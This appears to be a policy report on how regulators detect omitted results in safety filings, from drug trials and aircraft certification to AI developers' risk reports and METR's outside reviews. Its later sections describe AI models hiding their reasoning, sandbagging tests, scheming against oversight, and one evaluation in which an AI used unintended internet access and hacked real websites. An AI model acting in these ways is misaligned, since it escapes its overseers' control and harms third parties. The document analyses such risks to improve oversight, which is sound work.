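In the urn experiment, reviewers judged complete three-ball filings about right on average, including any bad balls in them. But across all versions of the experiment, each step in a filing's average grade changed their guesses by only about four-fifths as much as it should have. Reviewers therefore penalized worse filings too little, even though the game involved no lawyers, apologies or explanations.

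### Conclusions that reviewers would rather avoid

Reviewers who are capable of scepticism may still fail to use it when the sceptical conclusion is unpleasant. Hagenbach and Saucet tested this in 2,000 games. The filer disclosed a range, which could be vague but not false, and the reviewer guessed a number within it. For some reviewers, the number was a noisy measure of their own rank in an intelligence test they had just taken. For the others, it was a meaningless rank.

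Hagenbach and Saucet also varied what the filer wanted. Some filers earned more when the reviewer guessed a good rank. A vague message from them probably concealed a bad rank, so the sceptical conclusion hurt the reviewer's pride. Others earned more when the reviewer guessed a bad rank, so their vague messages probably concealed a good one and the sceptical conclusion was flattering. Reviewers always earned more for accurate guesses.

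Participants were significantly less sceptical when the sceptical conclusion was that they had done badly than when the rank meant nothing. The worse the rank implied by the sceptical conclusion, the less often they reached that conclusion. When it implied that they had done well, they were about as sceptical as with a meaningless rank, so thinking about their own intelligence was not enough to confuse them. The study measures the effect of wounded pride in a game with no feedback, and we don't know how strong the effect would be among regulators. The closest parallel is probably a regulator that approved an earlier version of a system and now has to consider whether the developer was hiding failures at the time.

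### From students to professional reviewers

Field studies suggest that businesses withhold and select evidence much as students do. Farina and colleagues cite research showing that food producers and restaurants disclosed less about nutrition and hygiene than the unravelling argument predicts, and that mutual fund companies advertised their better-performing funds. These studies are less informative about how a trained reviewer reads evidence than about how professionals disclose it.

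Professional reviewers have advantages the students lacked. They can spend months on a filing, consult colleagues and ask the filer questions. Ability seems to help too. In Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment, participants acting as reviewers who solved more puzzles in the intelligence test were more sceptical.

In other respects the students had an easier task than regulators do. They knew exactly how many balls the filer had, whereas a regulator often has to guess how many tests a developer ran. After each round of the urn game, they also saw everything the filer had held back, and in many versions they became more sceptical over the session. A regulator may read filings for decades without learning what any of them omitted, except after an accident or a leak. Such a regulator lacks the feedback that made reviewers more sceptical in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

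Companies also deal with the same regulators repeatedly, which might keep their filings honest. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied experts who made announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. An omitted test result is usually deniable unless someone outside the company has a record of the test, so a company's good reputation gives the regulator little assurance that its filings are complete.

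## Which rules and checks make omissions harder?

A company can safely deny having run a test if nobody outside it knows about the test. Most rules against omissions therefore either create an outside record of each test or make it risky to leave a result out. Drug trials offer the best evidence of how well such rules work, because researchers can compare the results companies gave the regulator with those published in journals.

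### Antidepressants at the regulator and in the journals

A company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a medicine in the United States. It must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data so that FDA statisticians can redo the analysis.

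Medical journals had no comparable system. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen positive results for 94 per cent of the published trials, although the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 trials positive.

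Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had not given a positive result, so anyone who knew that a trial had taken place but could find no article about it should have been about 96 per cent sure that it hadn't given a positive result. Doctors couldn't make this inference because they didn't know which trials existed.

The published articles did not reveal the omissions either. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* examined the same data with funnel plots, which show each trial's result against its precision and often look lopsided when small, unfavourable trials are missing. The plots showed no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although the share of trials left unpublished ranged from 0 to 67 per cent per drug.

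*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The next table uses the paper's slightly revised count for the older drugs. The effect size is the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
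|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Reporting improved, but a company's failed trials were still much less likely than its successful ones to reach doctors. The comparison covers only a few drugs of one kind, and it measures how well they work rather than how safe they are. The gap in effect size for the newer drugs also disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

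Between the two groups of approvals, journals began to require authors to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have led to much of it anyway. Their list of trials supports the case for registration. Of the 30 newer trials, 22 have a public registry number, and all 22 were published in some form. Six of the other eight were never published, and all six had failed. But those eight trials involved only two of the four drugs, so the difference may be due to the companies or the dates.

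### What a register has to record

With a register of tests, a reviewer can see how many results the filer had to choose from. For vilazodone, one of the newer antidepressants, journals published two trials, both positive. The FDA's files also included five that had failed. A reader of the published articles would have seen two successes in two trials rather than two in seven, and could not have corrected for the selection.

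The fewer successful trials a regulator requires, the more it needs to know about every trial that was run. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck in any one trial. If its maker runs seven trials, the chance of at least two successes is 1.2 per cent, but the chance of at least one is 16 per cent. According to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, FDA leaders announced in February 2026 that they would require one clinical trial by default instead of two.

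Even when others know that a test took place, the filer can still change what it counts as the result. In the 11 articles that presented unsuccessful trials as successes, the companies' chosen measure of benefit had shown no significant effect. The articles highlighted another measure that had, and nine left out the original one. Two of the newer trials failed separately, but a single article combined them and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which made the combined result significant. A register therefore has to record that a test will take place and fix its measure, method of analysis and stopping rule.

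A company can evade a register by running a test first and entering it only if it goes well. This is difficult with a drug trial, which takes months and involves hospitals and patients, but a software developer can run a safety test overnight and register it the next morning. Registration also covers only the tests specified in the rule. The FDA's register covers trials meant to support an application, so a company has some room to leave out an early trial by describing it as exploratory.

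### When companies ignore the register

The 2007 law requires companies and researchers to post the results of many trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6 per cent of the studies that very probably fall under the law and are past their deadline. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

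Even full compliance would leave large gaps, because the law exempts the earliest trials in humans. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* cites an estimate that the law covers slightly less than a quarter of all clinical trials. It also mentions an analysis in which up to 59 per cent of covered trials missed the deadline, a higher figure than the FDA's because it includes results that arrived late.

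The maximum penalty is $10,000 a day (Clinical Leader, 2026), or $3.65 million for a trial one year overdue. But The Good Men Project reports that the FDA had sent only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2017 and had never fined anyone. By the time of their follow-up, Turner and colleagues could cite more than $5 billion in theoretical fines, none of which had been collected. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the FDA sent two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex.

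The register is still useful when enforcement is weak, because outsiders can find the gaps. FDAAA TrialsTracker, an independent website, lists trials with overdue results. Its *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that the site allows 30 extra days for administrative delays before listing a trial as overdue. But exposure alone seems to change little. An advocacy group used the site's data to press 39 organizations with poor records, and UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026.

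### Lists of what a filing must contain

A list of required contents lets readers see when something is missing. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The current regulations, from 2015, list what each case must describe, including the major hazards and how the operator controls them. The regulator must accept the case before the installation operates. The operator must also submit material changes to the regulator, review the whole case at least every five years, and have independent people verify its safety-critical equipment. The standard conditions of a British nuclear licence similarly require the operator to have an adequate safety case, keep records, report incidents and review its cases periodically.

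These rules make omissions harder because they cover a period rather than a single filing. An operator that leaves out a fault this year will have to write about the same equipment again, with new inspection results and an incident record that it didn't choose. But an inspector can only check that each section is filled in and makes sense.

A filing can cover every required item and still conceal how much work remains. BAE Systems prepared the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave's review found that the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many hazards remained in these categories at the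 meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported accepting reports it had not read properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the risk of the fire that destroyed a Nimrod in 2006.

BAE's documents recorded the open hazards, and the customer was entitled to that information. A rule requiring the author to state the number of unresolved hazards on the first page would have fixed this omission with little effort. It would not have changed the assumption that the aircraft was safe, which affected how hard anyone looked for hazards.

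### Signed statements, and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can ask a senior person to sign a statement that the filing is complete, with a penalty if it is false. A filer that could otherwise legally leave out a result would then have to lie to do so. On the standard form for a US drug application, the signatory certifies that the submitted data are true and accurate, which covers only the results the company included. To cover omitted results, the statement has to say how many times the company ran each kind of test, including runs that it stopped early or excluded.

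A signatory can also honestly sign a false statement if the bad result never reached them. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how far a result can be from the people who need it. MCAS, the flight-control software that Jiang uses to introduce his aircraft example, could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It did so repeatedly, because of a faulty sensor reading, before crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Three official accounts describe different omissions:

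- A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result.
- In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group believed, and did not correct it. The group's report then left MCAS out, and so did the pilots' manuals. (In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors had charged.)
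- The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, while key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said that they did not.

The last finding means that a company may tell the regulator something without informing the person who makes the relevant decision. A statement of completeness should therefore list who at the regulator received each piece of information.

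In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can act without a pilot's command, including how they can fail, and to update those details when the design changes. Manufacturers that knowingly withhold this information face civil penalties. The FAA also required Boeing to redesign MCAS so that it compares two sensors before it acts. Because the disclosure rule specifies the kind of information that was missing in this case, it is easy to enforce for another system like MCAS but less useful for a different kind of hazard.

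Cases like these show that signed statements can support a prosecution afterwards, but not how many omissions signing prevents, because outsiders don't see the corrections a company makes before it signs.

### Duties after approval

A regulator can require a company to report what it learns once the system is in use. This covers results that did not exist when the company applied, and it shortens the time an earlier omission stays hidden, because accidents and complaints may reveal it. But the duty depends on the company recognizing and recording the problem. In 2015 the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years, a case mentioned in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026).

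Drug regulators also order new studies as a condition of approval. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although agency experts had objected to the limited safety data. It required the drug's maker to run a long safety study. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients, KFF Health News reports. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had probably or possibly caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

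KFF Health News found hundreds of such studies listed as delayed, some by more than ten years. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes research in *JAMA Network Open* which found that companies had met these obligations for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, and had published most of the results. Both findings can be true because KFF's count includes medical devices, and a company can complete a study many years late. For a safety regulator, the delay matters as much as the final completion rate because people use the product in the meantime. An approval that expires unless the result arrives on time would make the company bear the consequences of the delay.

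### Raw records and dated logs

To find omissions, an inspector has to start from the raw records and check that each test in them also appears in the filing.

Suppose a developer's machines recorded 1,000 test runs, and the filing leaves out ten failures. An inspector who picks 100 runs at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the omitted failures. If the filing leaves out only one failure, the chance falls to 10 per cent, so, as in the aircraft example, the fine would have to be more than ten times the value of approval to deter the omission. Random sampling therefore works well against a habit of omitting failures but is likely to miss the omission of one decisive result. The inspector can improve the odds by looking first at runs that ended early, gaps in the numbering and deleted files.

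All of this assumes that the records are intact. National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026) describes FDA letters to contract laboratories. One of these laboratories, outside the United States, had systematically destroyed analytical records and backdated documents. The drug companies that relied on it may not have known, so hiring an outside tester does not by itself protect the records.

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect changes to old entries. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering or deleting an old entry changes every code after it. If the developer gives the latest code to an outsider every day, it can't later rewrite the log without creating a mismatch. The log then proves that an entry existed by a certain date and that nobody has removed it since. But a developer can still run a test on a machine that doesn't write to the log,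 or enter a false result when it first records the test.

The dates on evidence affect what filers choose to show. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a system that switches between a good and a bad state over time. The filer obtains one piece of evidence about the state at a random moment and can disclose it at any time after that. The filer wants the reviewer to think well of the system for as long as possible.

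Suppose a system alternates between safe and unsafe, staying in each state for a year on average, and that the filer's only test result arrives after two years on average. The reviewer initially considers the two states equally likely. If results carry dates, a filer with a pass shows it at once, because waiting would not make it look more recent. A filer with a failure waits about 14 months. By then, someone may well have fixed the fault, and a reviewer who saw the failure would put the chance that the system is now safe at 45 per cent. Continued silence would lead the reviewer to the same estimate, so showing the failure no longer hurts the filer.

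Without dates, a filer may hold back even good news, so that an old pass will look like a new one. Kolb and Zhou prove that this happens in every equilibrium if the reviewer is confident enough at the start and the filer is patient enough. If the filer in the example discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the reviewer's starting estimate only has to be above 52 per cent.

This is a good argument for requiring dates on all results, but the requirement has limits. The filer discloses a failure only once doing so no longer hurts it, which may be too late for the reviewer. If an unsafe system never becomes safe again, the filer never discloses the failure, even if results must be dated. For permanent faults, such as an uncorrected flaw in an aircraft's design, the regulator still needs a duty to disclose and a way to detect breaches.

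### Employees who know

Some bad results exist only in people's memories, or in records that an inspector would not think to request. An employee can reveal them, and the law can protect that employee from dismissal. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave employees of aircraft manufacturers the whistleblower protection that airline workers already had. Offshore rules in Europe require a way for people to report safety concerns in confidence.

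A withheld failure is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. If each person who knows has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is about 40 per cent when ten people know and 10 per cent when two know. A company can therefore reduce the risk of a report by telling fewer people, which also makes it less likely that an honest engineer will notice the problem and fix it. Employees in different teams may each hold a harmless-looking part of the evidence, and a protected right to report doesn't help if they don't realize there is anything to report.

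Protection for employees who report omissions also has to work in practice. A legal remedy for dismissal may take years, and it does not help someone whose industry has only a few employers. The regulator can make reporting easier by telling employees exactly what the company has claimed. An engineer who knows the company ran eleven tests can report that one was left out only if she knows the filing lists ten.

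### An opposing party

Courts expect each side to find the evidence the other leaves out. A regulator could appoint or pay a challenger to argue against approval. The challenger could repeat tests, look for hazards the filer had no wish to find, and ask about results that seem to be missing. It would need access to do this well. For eight of the 12 older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

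A second source of evidence always adds some information directly, and it can also change what the filer discloses. In the model by Kartik and colleagues, each of two parties may hold evidence, which it can show or conceal. If neither showing nor concealing evidence costs anything, the second party has no effect on what the first discloses. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether showing or concealing is costly.

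Suppose a developer would accept a regulator's estimate ten percentage points lower to avoid showing its evidence, perhaps because the evidence reveals trade secrets. The developer thinks its system has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. The regulator would agree if it saw the evidence, but would put the chance at 20 per cent if the developer said nothing, so the developer is indifferent between showing the evidence and staying silent. Now suppose a challenger will run the earlier test, which safe systems pass 90 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 50 per cent. If the developer has shown its evidence, it expects the regulator's estimate to stay at 30 per cent on average. If it has stayed silent, it expects the test to raise the estimate from 20 to about 21 per cent on average, because it thinks a pass is more likely than the regulator does. The prospect of the test therefore makes the developer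 prefer to stay silent.

A penalty for concealment has the opposite effect. Suppose that the developer puts the chance of safety at 20 per cent, that silence would lead the regulator to put it at 30, and that the expected penalty for concealment is worth ten points. The developer is again indifferent. But now it expects the challenger's test to lower the estimate after silence from 30 to about 29, so it prefers to disclose. (Both examples hold the regulator's reading of silence fixed.)

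Kartik and colleagues prove that these effects have the same direction whether the two parties want the same verdict or opposite ones. When a filer loses by concealing results, the reviewer always gains from a second party. When a filer loses by disclosing them, it may respond to a second party by withholding so much more that the reviewer ends up worse off, even if the second party is an opponent. A regulator that wants to bring in challengers should therefore first make sure a filer loses more by concealing its results than by disclosing them, for instance by fining omissions or keeping trade secrets confidential.

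The rules of the debate also matter. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) consider two opposed advocates and a reader who simply averages the evidence they show. In their example, one-fifth of all observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. The advocate who wants a high estimate shows only 9s, and the other shows only 4s. If each side can fill its full share of the reader's attention with whatever it chooses, the two values get equal weight and the reader's estimate is 6.5.

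Now suppose each observation has its own place in the display, which stays empty if the advocate withholds it. The first advocate can fill only a fifth of its places and the second four-fifths, so 20 per cent of the values on display are 9s and the estimate is 5. At a hearing about a safety filing, the regulator could list the tests each side has run and give each test a fixed amount of time, which the side would lose if it withheld the result. The correction works in this example because both sides have equally large samples of the same evidence, but a challenger with a small budget will usually have much less evidence than the developer.

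### What no device can prove

Even if a regulator used all of these devices and a filer complied with every one, the filing would not be provably complete. The register contains only the tests that somebody entered, the log contains only what the connected machines did, and the signed statement covers only what the signatories knew. If an employee questioned a copy of an AI model at home, saw it explain something dangerous, and closed the program without saving anything, no search of the records would find that result. The employee could report it, but nobody could prove that no employee had ever seen such a thing.

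Registers, logs and inspections can make it less likely that a missing result exists. In the earlier model, with quality uniform on 0 to 1, readers estimated a silent filer's quality at 0.41 when there was an even chance that it held a result. If these checks together reduce the chance of a further, unrecorded result to 0.05, the estimate for a filer that is silent about it is 0.494, just below the 0.5 for a filer known to have no result. An honest filer that ran no further tests then loses almost nothing by being unable to prove it.

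The figure of 0.05 is a judgement, and a filer that tests outside the log probably has a reason to expect bad results. The regulator also can't check the figure against experience unless some hidden results eventually become known.

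## How are AI developers' safety reports checked for omissions?

AI developers face few of the checks that apply to drug companies and aircraft makers. As of the end of 2026, some laws require them to publish or file safety information, and several developers publish much more than they must. Outside reviewers have read a few of these reports alongside unpublished material. But none of the state laws described here requires a developer to list every safety test it ran, so reviewers mostly rely on what the developer tells them.

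### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main provisions, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under that framework, with their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

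Developers report separately on models they use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

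Because the developer writes the framework, it decides which assessments it has to summarize. Suppose a framework provides for four biology tests, and an engineer runs a fifth on her own initiative and gets an alarming result. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to report that result. But a developer that hid it while calling the model biologically harmless might violate the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, however, and the state would have to learn of the fifth test before it could enforce the ban.

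The law is stricter about redactions. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or public safety, for example, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, where possible, and keep the original for five years. Readers can therefore see that the developer withheld something, whereas they can't tell from the document if it never wrote up a result.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. National Law Review reported that the act originally banned knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in documents produced under it. Davis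 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended rule as a ban on materially false or misleading statements.

New York's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. If the state found one omission in ten, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only when hiding the result was worth less than $100,000.

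Illinois is the first of the three states to require an outside check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts its independent verification with the disclosure duties in California, New York and the European Union. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor must have access to the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published.

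An auditor with that access can compare a published summary with the assessment behind it. It is less clear whether the auditor would also find a test outside the developer's framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May before the bill became law, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The summaries it requires again cover only assessments under the developer's own framework. The developer could also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder to check a long filing against the raw records.

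The European Union's AI Act comes closest to penalizing incompleteness. The European Commission can request information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine a developer that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to answers to these requests, so the Commission has to know what to ask about. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to sending the Commission's AI Office safety reports on their riskiest models.

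The United States has no equivalent federal law. Tam writes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, but that none had become law by late November 2026. The administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

The most detailed public account of an outside check comes from METR, a research organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked METR to review a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which also describes how the review worked.

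Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams. It also shared sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist contained assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic was asked to confirm or correct each one. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability, and whether it had ever seen the model deliberately underperform in a test. Another item stated that Anthropic had not withheld any other information that "researchers would consider essential" for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

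That last item is close to a statement of completeness, although it covers only what the company knows and considers essential. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers or say whether the company had confirmed each item. The public knows which questions METR asked but has to rely on METR's judgement of the replies.

One checklist item was whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its reasons. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A general request to disclose everything relevant would probably not have revealed this, because Anthropic apparently didn't know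 there was anything to disclose.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time the review appeared, METR had interviewed only one person, whose answers were not substantially inconsistent with the company's. If one employee in five knew of something that contradicted the checklist and would have said so, one interview had a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, and five would have had a 67 per cent chance.

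METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers to the checklist, which gave them another way to correct the record. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage. METR could not directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into the newer models.

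Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable on balance, but recommended summarizing some of the removed information about differences between models. Anthropic then added a summary.

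### What a review of redactions can miss

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redacted passages. METR judged that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding of the risk, though it thought some information in one passage could be published with little downside.

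Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not review whether each answer belonged in the published report. Some of the answers led METR to withdraw or soften criticisms, so readers have to accept METR's word that those points were resolved. Other answers were less flattering to Anthropic. In one, it said that its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. A basic human check of the unscanned tasks largely reassured METR. A reviewer who looked only at redacted passages would not have found such information, because redactions cover only what the author had included in the report.

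The review also shows how a developer can present real results selectively. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Its risk report said that none of them believed it could. The system card, a longer document published with the model, revealed that three had first said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers to no after Anthropic followed up with them.

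Misunderstandings may explain the five original answers. But if a developer rechecks only the unfavourable answers, it won't catch any mistakes in the favourable ones. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on the five respondents, but said it was very uncertain how much this mattered. Since Anthropic had published the original answers elsewhere, a careful reader could find the discrepancy.

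In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report, on the risk from AI systems automating research. METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative answer, and negative answers supported the report's conclusion. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to accept the conclusion that the risk was very low.

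Anthropic revised its reports in response to METR's criticisms. During the 2025 review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. Such revisions improve the final report but can hide how the developer originally wrote it. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers start with its review of the original.

### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

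A reviewer can find an omission and still be unable to report it. METR's agreements with companies gave them different powers over its text.

| Review | The company's power over METR's text | What readers couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Review before publication; no changes made | Anthropic's answers to the checklist |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto; one minor point reworded | Whether private answers belonged in the report |
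| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Redaction of their own information, but no veto | Whether any other company had withdrawn |

In March 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it allowed METR to say publicly at any time that the review was under way. Outsiders who knew about the review would have noticed if it never appeared, so a veto would have looked like bad news. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not veto them.

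The last row of the table refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, but had no right to approve the public report. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

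This statement is more useful than a company's own assurance because METR had seen the removed material. But it can't cover anything the companies never showed METR. Deciding what was important also required judgement, and METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims and that the report doesn't note these removals.

METR also let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose one company in four has a serious problem, and half of those companies withdraw when the reviewer finds it. Only 14 per cent of the remaining companies then have a serious problem, instead of 25 per cent, and readers cannot correct for this because they have no list of withdrawals.

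METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both the option to withdraw and its fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Each decision may have been reasonable, but all of them favoured the companies.

### How readers received Anthropic's August 2026 report

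Anthropic published another risk report, 186 pages long, in August 2026. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, recommended in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust request one next time.

Mowshowitz nevertheless found the report a moderately positive sign, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic had disclosed several problems that it didn't have to, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected the company to reveal them all.

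Anthropic deserves some credit for these admissions, because they weaken its argument that it would notice a misbehaving model. But the favourable reading depends on the condition Mowshowitz attached to it. Readers can't tell from the August report whether Anthropic discloses everything, since companies that disclose selectively sometimes make damaging admissions too.

Even an open company can report only what it has noticed. Mowshowitz points out that in one Anthropic evaluation the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three of these cases involved hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past tests, which it began after events at OpenAI. Reporting deadlines don't help with this kind of delay if they start when the developer learns of the incident, as in the May version of the Illinois bill.

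Readers can find some gaps without private access. Mowshowitz objected that the report's main threat models left out cyberattacks, and that its revised threshold for biological weapons was based only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. Anyone who knows the field can notice a missing hazard by reading the report, but outsiders cannot tell whether a test result was left out.

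### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested how much a team could learn mainly from published documents. Six reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

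According to the safety case, the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require it to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation. Tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these abilities. The reviewers looked for cases where severe harm had not required such abilities, and found two. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to losses of more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases, people with privileged access caused the harm by accident, without stealth and under ordinary oversight. This suggests that a misaligned model with similar access might not need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm deliberately.

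The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. In the first, they argued that the tests were too narrow and couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose. In the second, they challenged the reliance on human oversight, since AI systems can work too fast and produce too much for people to check. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organization and processes behind it.

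In a counter-case, someone is assigned to argue against the filing, and they can do this without the developer's cooperation. Trying to show that a system is unsafe also helps reviewers resist the developer's assumptions. Reviewers can find weaknesses in the argument this way, but they can't discover a bad result that the developer withheld.

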